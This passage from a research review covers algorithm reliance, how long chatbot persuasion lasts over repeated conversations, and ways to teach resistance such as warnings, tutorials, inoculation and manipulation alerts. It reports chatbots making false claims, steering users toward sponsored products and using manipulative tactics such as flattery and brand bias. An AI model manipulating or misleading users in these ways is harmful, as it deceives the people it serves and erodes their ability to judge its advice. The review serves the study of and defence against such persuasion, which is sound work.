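Participants could easily appreciate the credit AI's accuracy because they saw how well they had done after each session. At Zara, better information about revenue increased the software's influence. Judges get much worse feedback, because they can't see whether a defendant they kept in jail would have committed a crime if released. Doctors who never order a biopsy have the same gap in their evidence.

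A judge would learn very little about a score's usefulness even from knowing how all their cases turned out. Stevenson and Doleac found that predictions of reoffending explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended, even under ideal conditions, which corresponds to a correlation of at most 0.17. To have an 80% chance of detecting a relationship that weak, a judge would need careful records of about 260 cases. So a score can be useful across a whole state even if no single judge has good reason to notice. If judges stopped using it because they saw no benefit, their experience was too limited to show whether they were right.

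#### What people know and what they want

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020) points out that companies often allow overrides because managers may have information the algorithm lacks. For example, a shop manager may have heard that a nearby road is about to close. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* describes data from a large retailer, where managers could improve on forecasts by selectively overriding them when there was little past data or conditions were very uncertain. Their overrides could do harm when other people pressured them or their incentives conflicted with the company's.

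The judges' leniency towards the young and the planners' concern for their colleagues reflect goals that weren't built into the algorithms, not private information. If a planner overrides a schedule because she knows about a road closure, the company can add closures to the system's data. But if she overrides it because it is unfair to a driver, more accurate predictions of journey times won't persuade her to follow it, and arguably shouldn't.

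Many overrides in these studies are therefore not signs of algorithm aversion. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of judges' pretrial release decisions, gives another reason for overrides. Scores that misrepresent risk can undermine the legitimacy of the officials who use them, so a judge who has to defend a decision in public may worry about appearing to rely on a score.

#### What happens if people do nothing

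Reliance may also depend on whether people follow the advice by default. In the Korean credit experiments, a student's first estimate stood unless the student answered "yes" when asked whether to accept the AI's advice and change the estimate. This may be one reason the students kept two-thirds of their ratings. If the system had entered its own rating unless they objected, they might have relied on it much more, even with the same opinion of the AI. Judges and Zara managers can likewise carry on as before by ignoring a recommendation, much as doctors can dismiss a clinical alert.

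The default's role is hard to judge from these cases because the settings also differ in many other ways. The Kentucky law comes closest to isolating the effect of how advice is presented, because it added a recommendation to risk levels that judges could already see. The large initial effect suggests that presentation matters, but its later decline suggests that the effect may not last.

### Opposite trends behind one average

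Average reliance on an AI can stay the same while individuals' reliance changes a great deal. If 100 managers each delegate half of their decisions to an AI, and a year later 50 of them delegate 80% and the other 50 delegate 20%, the average is still 50%. A company that looked only at the average would miss that one group might be checking too little and the other might be ignoring good advice.

A falling average, like a falling weight on advice, is ambiguous. In Kentucky, every judge may have drifted about halfway back to old habits, or half of them may have stopped using the recommendations completely. A reminder to all judges might help in the first case, but in the second the state would do better to find out why particular judges had stopped. The American Constitution Society (2018) notes in a brief on risk assessment that judges vary widely in how readily they release low-risk defendants,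 so the second possibility is realistic.

Such differences can also affect who is harmed. Across Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that risk scores had widened the gap between sentences for black and white defendants. But in the courts where the scores seemed to influence judges most, sentences for black defendants rose relative to those for white defendants. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges in those courts also sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

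## Whether repeated conversations make chatbots more or less persuasive

A judge who disagrees with a risk score can ignore it, but a chatbot can answer her objections. It can also argue about questions that have no agreed correct answer, such as whether a government should cap rents. Researchers have measured closely how far one such conversation moves people's opinions, but they know much less about the effect of repeated conversations.

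### What one conversation does, and how long it lasts

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with large language models that tried to persuade them of a particular position. In the average condition, the conversation raised their agreement by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36–42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

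In a later series of experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 of the people they had tried to persuade rated the same issues again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. In another experiment, people received a £1 bonus and were asked to donate some of it to charity. The AI raised donations by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

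Persuasion seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If 40% of an effect survived each month, only 1% would remain after five months, but 14% of the AI's effect in the expert study remained after five to ten months. The two sets of experiments used different models and issues, so this comparison is rough.

Smaller studies have also found effects that outlast the conversation. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* found that a chatbot's influence on moral judgements persisted for at least two weeks. Sheen (2025) had GPT-3.5 argue with people about free trade and legal markets for kidneys, using four kinds of argument. All four were persuasive at first, but after seven weeks only stories still had an effect, although a change across all participants was still detectable after 18 weeks.

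Some chatbots change their own positions more than they change their users' opinions. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, studied 266 people, some of whom debated a controversial topic with a chatbot that started with its own position. The people's opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's position moved towards theirs. So if a user and her chatbot agree more after a year, it may be the chatbot's position that changed.

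### From the first conversation to the tenth

People in the 2025 experiments had only one or two conversations. Many in the expert study had more, on different issues, and the researchers' statistical model accounted for how many each person had already had. But the researchers assumed in that model that the AI was equally persuasive in a person's first and fifth conversations, so the results can't show whether its persuasiveness changed. People also chose whether to come back for more conversations. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a human or an AI, so they had little chance to form an opinion of AI persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues say future work should test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects.

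Small differences in how people respond to repetition could matter a lot over time. Suppose a chatbot argues with someone about the same issue every month. The first conversation moves her 10 points, and 40% of her total change remains by the next one. The table shows her total change right after a conversation, depending on whether each conversation has a weaker effect than the last, the same effect or a stronger one.

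| Conversation | Each 10% weaker | All equally strong | Each 10% stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2nd | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| 4th | 12.6 | 16.2 | 20.6 |
| 10th | 7.0 | 16.7 | 37.1 |

After two conversations, the three totals are so close that only a very large experiment could detect the differences. After ten, the highest is more than five times the lowest. Even if every conversation is equally strong, the total levels off at just under 17 points, because by then she loses as much between conversations as she gains from each one.

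### Why repetition could help or hurt

Repeated conversations could strengthen a chatbot's influence in some ways and weaken it in others. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested how often people chose sponsored books. In its most persuasive condition, people chose them 61% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from picking at random. Someone who kept shopping with such a chatbot might come to trust it and buy more of what it recommended, or might grow sceptical and buy less.

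#### Familiar claims seem truer

Psychologists have repeatedly found that people are more likely to believe a statement they have seen before, even if they have no evidence for it. They call this the illusory truth effect. The first repetition usually increases belief the most.

The illusory truth effect could make a chatbot's claims more persuasive if it repeats them over several weeks, whether or not they are true. In the 2025 experiments, 19% of the models' claims were rated more inaccurate than accurate in fact-checking. However, illusory truth experiments often repeat a statement word for word, while a chatbot may phrase the same claim differently each time.

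#### A useful record builds credibility

People also find an argument more convincing from a source they consider credible. Someone whose chatbot has fixed her spreadsheet and explained her blood test may find it somewhat more credible when she asks it about rent caps. Experience can also lower credibility. The assistants that Jones and colleagues made consistently wrong lost credibility, but only when participants learned the correct answers.

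Political arguments rarely come with that kind of feedback, and people seem to be bad at spotting false claims on their own. In the expert study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones. A chatbot could therefore mislead someone repeatedly without seeming less reliable to her.

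#### Repeated appeals wear out

Advertising researchers have found that people often respond better to an advertisement over the first few exposures and then worse, as they get bored or think of objections. They call this decline wear-out. A chatbot can delay boredom by changing its examples, much as warnings that change their appearance hold attention longer, and it can answer new objections.

Changing the wording won't necessarily hide the chatbot's aim, though. If it recommends the same brand of running shoe in every conversation about exercise, a user may start to wonder who is paying for the advice. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) describes the persuasion knowledge model, according to which people who recognise an attempt to persuade them may resist the message or reinterpret it. A warning can alert people in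 advance, as in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), but a regular user might also notice the attempt without one.

#### New information runs out

A chatbot could also lose influence because it has already made its best points. In the expert study, the number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, but with diminishing returns. When the researchers limited the AI to a human's speed and message length, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its effect fell by 4.2 points.

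If the same pattern held across conversations, a second conversation with 37 new claims about the same issue would add only about 2.6 points to the first one's 13.9, even if the person had forgotten nothing in between. This is a rough estimate, because the limited AI was also slower and nobody has tested whether claims add up this way over several days. It applies only to conversations about one issue, since the chatbot would have new claims to make if the user changed the subject from rent caps to nuclear power.

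Persuasion shows signs of levelling off even within a conversation. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) measured people's acceptance of a persuasive message after each of five turns. In the control condition, acceptance rose after the first turn but did not change significantly from the third to the fourth or from the fourth to the fifth. The message may have stopped gaining acceptance, or the later gains may have been too small for the experiment to detect.

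### Four weekly conversations in Italy

The most direct evidence on repeated conversations comes from *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), which collected conversations between 770 Italian adults and four models in the spring of 2025. Each person had a ten-turn conversation once a week for four weeks, always with the same model (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek V3 or a Mistral model) and about the same topic (climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation).

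After each conversation, participants rated how convinced they were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. They also rated how human the chatbot seemed and said how much of an imaginary €100 they would keep instead of donating it to a relevant charity.

#### Stable answers, but no weekly averages

*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) found that these answers were quite stable. Across the four ratings, the median change from one week to the next was about 10 points on a 100-point scale, in either direction. People who said they were very convinced of their initial arguments rarely became much less so. Their reports of opinion change varied more, and many were between 60 and 90.

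This doesn't show whether the chatbots became more or less persuasive, because different trends could produce the same median change of 10 points. If half of the participants moved up 10 points and the other half moved down 10, the average would stay the same. If everyone moved up 10 points every week, the average would rise by 30 between the first week and the fourth. People tended to stay in the same part of the scale, so such a large rise is unlikely, but there could be a smaller trend. The analysis reports how people moved between ranges of the scale, but its main text doesn't give weekly averages. The data are public, so other researchers could calculate them.

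The ratings would still be hard to interpret, because a person can feel influenced without changing her mind. Carrillo and colleagues themselves treat reported opinion change as a sense of having been influenced, not a direct measure of changed beliefs. People also weren't asked which way their opinions had changed, so someone who had become more worried about climate change could give the same answer as someone who had become less worried.

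A different problem with the conviction ratings is that they may miss influence from earlier conversations. Participants wrote at least 50 words about their position at the start of a conversation and rated their conviction only at the end. By the fourth week, a participant's "initial arguments" might include points she had picked up from the chatbot in the first three. She could then report complete conviction in a position the chatbot had helped to form, much as a first estimate can already reflect an adviser's earlier influence.

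#### A test that favoured resistance

The conversations also differed from ordinary ones. Cards on the chat screen encouraged people to ask for more details, explain why the chatbot was wrong or question whether it was sure. With each person's first message, the model received a hidden instruction to point out any fallacies in their arguments, and it later received instructions not to let them change the subject. Because these instructions gave the model no position to argue for, Talk2AI is a better test of whether people stand by their views under repeated criticism than of what happens when a chatbot promotes a particular view.

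Every participant talked to an AI, so nobody knows how much their answers would have changed without one. Writing about an opinion four times in a month could by itself make people surer of it.

Drop-out was also high. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 completed all four conversations, and the researchers kept 770 of them after checking the data. If people who found the chatbot tedious left after the first or second week, the results would miss their lower ratings and understate wear-out. The people who found the chatbot most persuasive might also have been the most willing to stay.

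#### People who reported more change

Participants who trusted language models more tended to report more opinion change. A statistical model based on participants' characteristics and conversations explained 17% of the variation in reported change. Allowing for other stable differences between participants raised this to 55%, so some consistently reported more change than others.

The paper's title claims that these models can persuade "only psychologically susceptible humans", which goes further than the data allow. The researchers didn't vary anyone's trust, and people who trust AI may just be more willing to say that it influenced them. Still, the differences between people suggest that an average trend could hide opposite trends in different people, as it can among managers who delegate to an algorithm.

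Participants completed the trust questionnaire before every conversation, so researchers could check whether the same person reported more change in the weeks when they trusted AI more. Comparing trusting people with distrustful people would be weaker evidence that growing trust makes people easier to persuade.

### Differences in models and methods

None of these studies randomly assigned people to have different numbers of persuasive conversations. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* has some features of such a trial. It included a group without a chatbot, so 12 conversations can be compared with none, but not with one or four. Its participants also asked for advice on personal topics of their choice, and the chatbots weren't trying to persuade them of a particular view.

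Comparing existing studies can't answer the question either. Hölbling and colleagues combined 12 comparisons between language models and human persuaders, from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, the two were about equally persuasive, with a standardised difference of 0.02. About 76% of the variation in results came from real differences between the comparisons rather than chance. No single factor, such as the model, the subject or whether people could reply, explained a significant part of this variation. Together, these factors explained 82% of the differences, but with only 12 results, that could partly be due to chance.

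The researchers did not record how many sessions each study had, so their analysis can't show whether repetition mattered. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation. The researchers' search also ended in May 2025, before the experiments in which AI beat expert humans.

Updates to a model can also change how persuasive it is during a long-term study. In the 2025 experiments, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8.

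### Lasting change and openness to the next argument

The best-supported finding is that the persuasive effect of one conversation fades. Most of it disappears within months, although a small part can last. No one has tested whether repeated conversations build on what remains. The evidence for saturation is indirect, and it suggests mainly that each new conversation about the same issue will persuade people less than the one before.

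These findings concern opinions on an issue that people have already discussed with a chatbot. They don't show how people will respond when it argues about something else, which is closer to what most people mean by becoming more or less resistant. Suppose a chatbot persuades two people to support rent caps. Three months later, the first may have returned to her old opinion but remember the chatbot as well informed, and so be easier to persuade about nuclear power. The second may still support rent caps but have noticed that the chatbot always argues for one side, and so discount what it says about nuclear power. A follow-up survey about rent caps would show more influence on the second person.

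In the month-long study of fake news, participants agreed with the chatbot more often in later sessions, which hints that openness to a chatbot can grow. But the chatbot's advice was almost always right, and people can agree in conversation without changing their beliefs. Talk2AI kept each person on one topic, so it can't separate openness to the chatbot from familiarity with the chatbot's arguments.

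A trial could separate the cumulative effect of repeated conversations on one topic from a change in how easily the chatbot persuades people on others. It would randomly assign people to have one, four or ten persuasive conversations about rent caps, then have everyone discuss nuclear power with the same chatbot. Comparing the groups' opinions on rent caps would show how much the effects of the earlier conversations had added up. Comparing how much their opinions on nuclear power changed would show whether those conversations had made them more open or more resistant to persuasion. Control groups would need to have the same number of conversations about a neutral topic, such as cooking, before discussing nuclear power, because getting used to a chatbot might also change how people respond to it.

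The expert study already has some of the data such a trial would collect, since many of its participants discussed several issues. Its researchers could check whether the AI moved people more or less in their later conversations. They would have to account for these participants choosing to return and not knowing when they were talking to an AI.

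## Whether resistance to AI persuasion can be taught, and how long it lasts

Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations with a chatbot make people harder to persuade, but psychologists have tried to teach resistance to persuasion since the early 1960s. Their best-known method is inoculation, which warns people about an argument and shows them a weakened version of it, along with a refutation, before they encounter the full version.

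### Refuting arguments in advance

In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, McGuire (1961) studied health beliefs that almost nobody questioned at the time, such as the belief that everyone should see a doctor once a year. He reasoned that people who have never heard a belief attacked are confident in it but unprepared to defend it, much as someone raised in a germ-free environment has no immunity to a virus.

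In the experiment, 168 students read passages of about 600 words. Some passages gave reasons for a belief. Others mentioned that people sometimes attacked the belief, then refuted two of their arguments in detail. Students also read a strong attack on the belief, which either developed the refuted arguments or used new ones. For example, a student might read a refutation of the claim that annual check-ups would swamp medical facilities, then an attack using the new argument that check-ups encourage hypochondria.

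The table shows how strongly students held a belief, on a 15-point scale, when the defence came before the attack. Without any attack or defence, the average was 12.44.

| Defence | Attack used refuted arguments | Attack used new arguments |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.94 |
| Supporting arguments only | – | 10.54 |
| Refutation only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Refutation gave people almost complete protection against the arguments it refuted but none against new ones. Arguments supporting the belief gave little protection on their own, but adding them to a refutation helped people resist new arguments. McGuire argued that a refutation makes people realize their belief is vulnerable, which gives them a reason to take the supporting arguments seriously.

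Supporting arguments raised belief the most before any attack, to 13.48, but protected it the least against attack. People's confidence in a belief is therefore a poor guide to how well they will resist attacks on it.

The weakness against new arguments matters for AI because a chatbot can make dozens of claims in one conversation, and nobody can refute them all in advance. McGuire thought people might need time to think of their own supporting arguments. In two earlier studies, which left two days or a week between the refutation and the attack, refutation alone had protected against new arguments. He also warned that the results might not apply to controversial beliefs, which people already know others dispute. Chatbots in persuasion experiments usually argue about such beliefs.

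### Learning tactics from experience

People may also learn to resist persuasion without being taught. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people develop and use knowledge of others' persuasive goals and tactics. Someone buying her first car might be grateful when the salesperson goes to ask the manager for a special discount. By her third car, she may recognise this as a routine and become more careful when it happens.

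Regular use of chatbots may not teach people to resist persuasion in the way that dealing with salespeople does. A car buyer knows that the salesperson wants to sell her something, while a person asking a chatbot about hotels may not suspect that it is promoting particular ones. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a shopping experiment in which fewer than one in four participants noticed that a chatbot was steering them. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), as summarised in the online course notes *Persuasion and attitude change*, found that people's ability to infer a persuasive motive depends partly on how much attention they can spare, and a user busy planning a trip may have little.

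Ordinary use also lacks the other parts of inoculation. The car buyer might later find the same model cheaper elsewhere, but someone misled by a chatbot about rent caps may never find out. The chatbot is also unlikely to refute its own arguments. Users may even enjoy the conversations that should worry them. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, in which users rated conversations higher when they had more potential to distort the users' beliefs or decisions.

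Komissarov, who teaches courses on AI, argues that students must experience an AI's failures, with real consequences, because being told about them isn't enough. Komissarov bases this on informal observations of students, who tended to start out uncritical, become frustrated when the AI failed, and end up trusting it for some tasks but not others. Komissarov also compares telling students about AI's errors to McGuire's supporting arguments, but the comparison is doubtful because those arguments reassured people that they were right, while students who hear about AI's errors learn that they could be wrong.

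Direct evidence on the effect of experience is limited. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) asked 274 US adults about their background before a chatbot tried to persuade them to give money or choose a particular hotel. Neither experience with AI nor self-rated expertise predicted who would give in. People who reported more experience with persuasion were more likely to give in. These were self-reports from a fairly small sample, so they don't rule out a modest benefit from experience.

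### A short warning before a political conversation

A warning supplies one part of inoculation, the sense of threat, but doesn't refute any arguments. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand tested a warning on 3,208 Americans in September 2026. Their warning was that large language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue. All participants then talked with a model that tried to change their political views.

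In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. The warning reduced the change in their attitudes by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.9). In the second, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The same warning reduced the change by 3.2 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. A version that also disclosed which way the model would argue reduced it by 3.5 points, so the disclosure made no detectable difference.

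Across both experiments, warnings cut attitude change by 48% (37% to 60%). The researchers calculated the reduction as a percentage because the change without a warning varied greatly between topics. The combined reduction was only 2.1 points.

The percentage may understate how much the warning protected people. The model argued against the initial view of everyone who held a clear view. Some of them would probably have given a more moderate answer the second time even without the model's arguments, and no warning could have prevented that part of the change.

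This warning worked much better than the warning about AI errors in the image-classification experiments, perhaps because the tasks differed. People classifying images had to work out which advice to reject, while people discussing politics could resist simply by changing their minds less. Because the political questions had no agreed correct answers, any reduction in attitude change counted as protection, so the experiments couldn't show whether people had become more discerning or just more distrustful in general.

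Orchinik and Rand measured trust in generative AI and found that the warning lowered it by a non-significant 0.8 points out of 100. They take this as a sign that the warning protected people against political persuasion without making them distrust AI in general. But trust and reliance can change separately, and the model never gave anyone balanced or helpful advice, so the experiment couldn't show whether the warning made people reject good advice. The small change in trust could also be a bad sign, because people who trust AI as much as before may apply little of the warning in their next conversation.

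Orchinik and Rand call for tests of factual beliefs and of helpful persuasion, such as a chatbot talking someone out of a conspiracy theory. The experiments also did not show whether people who read the warning once would still resist a chatbot weeks later. If people needed to see the warning before every conversation, they might get used to it and respond to it less.

Not every disclosure works. Fan and colleagues cite research showing that labeling messages as AI-generated doesn't reliably make them less persuasive. Those labels identify the writer but not the writer's motive. "Sponsored" labels do disclose a motive, but they also made no significant difference in the shopping experiment that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite. The political warning's success may therefore not extend to shopping.

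### Playing the part of a language model

Fan and colleagues tried a longer lesson, a tutorial of about 15 minutes called LLMimic, in which participants played the part of a large language model in training. They predicted the next words in a text, imitated model answers to questions, and picked which of two acceptable responses would earn a higher reward. A control group watched an 11-minute video about the history of AI.

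Everyone then talked with a chatbot in one of three situations, none of which involved paying real money. The chatbot asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money from them for no particular cause, or helped them book a hotel while promoting certain "featured" ones. People who had done the tutorial had 42% lower odds of giving in. If half the control group gave in, about 37% of the tutorial group would have done so, with a confidence interval of 26% to 49%.

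The tutorial made people less likely to give in to the charity as well as to the swindler, although the experiment was too small to reliably measure the effect in each situation. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial may have built general resistance, but they also point to signs of discernment. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had done the tutorial offered the charity more than the control group did ($72 against $63) and the swindler less ($43 against $61). These figures leave out everyone who refused, though, and the tutorial may have changed who refused.

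It is also unclear how the tutorial worked. It raised people's scores on an AI literacy questionnaire, but those scores didn't predict who resisted. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups. The tutorial also included examples of manipulation and had participants select persuasive messages about losing weight, so its effect may have come from practice with persuasive tactics rather than from learning how models work. The experiment had no follow-up, so the protection may have lasted only for the session.

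### Alerts during a conversation

Software can also point out manipulative tactics during a conversation. People then don't have to remember a lesson, but this approach depends on the software recognising the tactics.

Smith and colleagues avoided that problem in their test of tactic labels. The manipulative model chose a tactic before writing each reply, and the labels came directly from its plan. They reduced the shift in people's beliefs towards the model's harmful aim by 78%, from 15.3 points to 3.3. A tool for ordinary chatbots wouldn't have access to such plans. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them. The reduction is therefore better evidence of what accurate labels could do than of what current software could achieve.

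Even with labels, people challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6% of their messages. They disputed its claims or reasoning in 28.4% and offered no resistance in 40.5%. People who went along with it more often tended to change their beliefs more (a correlation of 0.28), though their messages may have reflected the change rather than caused it.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a tool that detected the tactics itself. A cartoon dog beside the chat barked when an AI classifier flagged flattery, bias towards a brand, claims of human experience, unrequested topics or harmful advice. 150 people planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used each tactic once per task. After each tactic, participants made a decision that showed whether they had followed the chatbot's lead. In one case, the chatbot favoured a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than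 the alternative.

| Group | Followed the chatbot's steering |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Alert they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Alert they had to answer in writing | 63.0% |

People with dismissible alerts followed the chatbot in about five of ten decisions, compared with about seven for people with no help. The group that had to write a reply did not differ significantly from either of these groups. Two more groups learned about the tactics beforehand, and one of them also wrote an example of a manipulative message. Neither did significantly better than the group with no help. With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed moderate benefits from these methods.

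The advance lessons may have failed because they left people to recognise the tactics themselves. Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. People with the dismissible alerts didn't flag significantly more than the others, even though they resisted more. Recognition and resistance also didn't always go together for individual tactics. Participants flagged claims of human experience most often (14% of the time), yet followed the chatbot's lead in 73% of those cases. People who were better at spotting misinformation flagged more messages but followed the chatbot just as often.

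Neither experiment tested people after taking the alerts away, so neither shows that alerts teach resistance. People who get used to alerts might pay less attention to manipulation themselves, as they do with other automation that is usually right. An alert system is also an AI adviser, and it can be wrong. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a study in which a faulty monitor turned people away from accurate information. Their own classifier looked for the same five tactics that the researchers had told the chatbot to use, which made detection easier than it would be elsewhere.

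Smith and colleagues worry that alerts may make people feel safe continuing to talk to a manipulative chatbot, when the best protection for some users would be to end the conversation.

### How quickly taught resistance fades

Researchers have followed the effects of inoculation against misinformation for about a month, much longer than in any of these tests with chatbots. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) tested three kinds of lesson in five experiments with 11,759 participants, reported in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*.

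The first intervention was a text that prepared people for a misleading petition about the scientific consensus on climate change. The second was *Bad News*, a game in which players spread invented misinformation using six common tactics. The third was a short video about emotionally manipulative language. Some people received a booster after eight or nine days. The table gives each effect's size compared with a control group, in standard deviations.

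| Lesson | Immediately | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25–0.44 |

The text lost about half of its effect in eight days. At that rate, only 9% would have remained after 29 days, but 38% did, so the decline probably slowed, as forgetting does. McGuire had expected resistance to new arguments to grow for a while before fading, but Maertens and colleagues found that most of the loss came early. The video's effect was still significant after 29 days in their largest follow-up, although they write in the paper's discussion that video effects lost significance within two weeks.

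#### Memory and motivation

A lesson might wear off because people forget it or because they stop caring about the threat. To test these explanations, the researchers gave people who had seen the video different boosters. One repeated the original video, one reminded people how to spot manipulative language, and one reminded them only that misinformation is dangerous.

The reminder about danger did not make people more motivated to resist or help them remember the lesson. After 29 days, people who received it resisted persuasion about as well as those without a booster (0.26 against 0.23). The reminder about language improved memory of the lesson, and the people who received it showed the strongest resistance of any group (0.44). Across the experiments, people's scores on a memory test predicted their resistance better than their stated motivation did.

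Memory isn't the whole explanation, though. Repeating the video improved memory at least as much as the reminder about language did, but left resistance at only 0.25. A second version of the game also improved memory but had no significant effect on resistance. Some of these differences may be due to chance. People who learn easily may also remember lessons better and spot manipulation better, without one causing the other.

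These results suggest that reminding chatbot users how manipulation works would be more useful than warning them again that AI can be dangerous. Maertens and colleagues found signs that being quizzed on a lesson also strengthens it, so an occasional practice question might help. But their participants judged petitions and social media posts, which can't adapt to a reader's objections, so lessons about chatbots could fade faster or slower.

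### Spotting tactics and judging truth

Critics of inoculation, particularly of misinformation games, have argued that it teaches general distrust instead of discernment. Researchers can distinguish the two with signal detection theory, which separately measures how well people tell true from false (d′) and how readily they call anything false (response bias).

*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* describes Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's re-analysis of five published experiments that had seemed to show that inoculation worked. The re-analysis found that the game changed response bias but not people's ability to tell true posts from false ones. In the paper's own experiment, players likewise became more inclined to call posts false, with little or no gain in accuracy.

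*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion after combining 33 experiments with a total of 37,025 participants. Both games and videos made people better at distinguishing reliable from unreliable news, with no increase in response bias. In the blog post *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford calls this a direct rebuttal of the earlier re-analysis. Two of the researchers, Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden, have helped to develop and test inoculation lessons, so a replication by sceptics would be valuable. Still, the analysis covers far more data than the critics' and uses the same kind of method.

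*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* also found little sign of general distrust. A lesson focused on accuracy made people slightly better at recognising false claims that supported delaying climate action (an effect of 0.11 standard deviations). It didn't meaningfully change how they judged true claims on either side or false claims supporting action.

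Inoculation may also improve people's judgement more than it changes their behaviour. A 2023 meta-analysis, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, found that inoculation improved people's judgements of credibility by 0.20 standard deviations but didn't significantly reduce their intention to share misinformation. The studies of sharing varied so much that a real reduction remains possible.

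#### When manipulative wording is a poor clue

Even if training doesn't make people more distrustful in general, it may not help them judge what is true, because a manipulative message can be true and a calm one false. Suppose someone learns to reject emotional headlines, then sees 50 true headlines and 50 false ones. If 40 of the false headlines and 10 of the true ones are emotional, she judges 80 of the 100 correctly. If half of each are emotional, she judges only 50 correctly, which is no better than guessing.

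*Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies, with 7,286 people, that tested whether inoculation helps people tell true headlines from false ones. The researchers based the headlines on real true and false news and varied whether the wording was emotionally manipulative. An inoculation video helped people recognise the manipulative wording but not tell true headlines from false ones. When the researchers also drew people's attention to accuracy, people became better at judging truth, because they believed more of the true headlines.

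This finding is compatible with the meta-analysis of 33 experiments. Pennycook and colleagues point out that earlier research had mostly tested whether people could identify tactics, often using invented posts that made no true or false claims. People could do well on such a test by recognising the tactic they had just learned about.

Lessons about emotional language may be even less useful against chatbots that persuade by making many factual claims. False claims from a chatbot are hard to notice, so a user has to check some of what it says to resist this kind of persuasion. A reminder to think about accuracy may help only if she has the time and knowledge to check.

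## How months of chatbot use change closeness, trust and willingness to delegate

People can look up a chatbot's claim about housing costs, but someone who asks it whether to leave her husband may never find out if the advice was good. She then can't learn from the chatbot's errors the way people in the forecasting experiments learned from an algorithm's. She may instead judge it by how well it seems to understand her. If she feels closer to it every week, its influence over her could grow without her having any better reason to trust it.

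Four randomised trials have followed people through repeated conversations. In *Tailored to you* and *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, people asked chatbots for advice on personal matters. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenAI to vary what people discussed with ChatGPT. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with users.

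| Trial | Length | People | What differed between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tailored to you* | 5 daily sessions | 992 | No personalisation, memory of earlier conversations, or knowledge of the user from a survey |
| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | 12 sessions in 3 weeks | 1,364 | A sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or no chatbot |
| Shi and colleagues | 28 days | 981 | Personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics |
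| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks, every weekday | 2,028 | Five chatbots from cold to very warm; emotional or political topics; memory or no memory |

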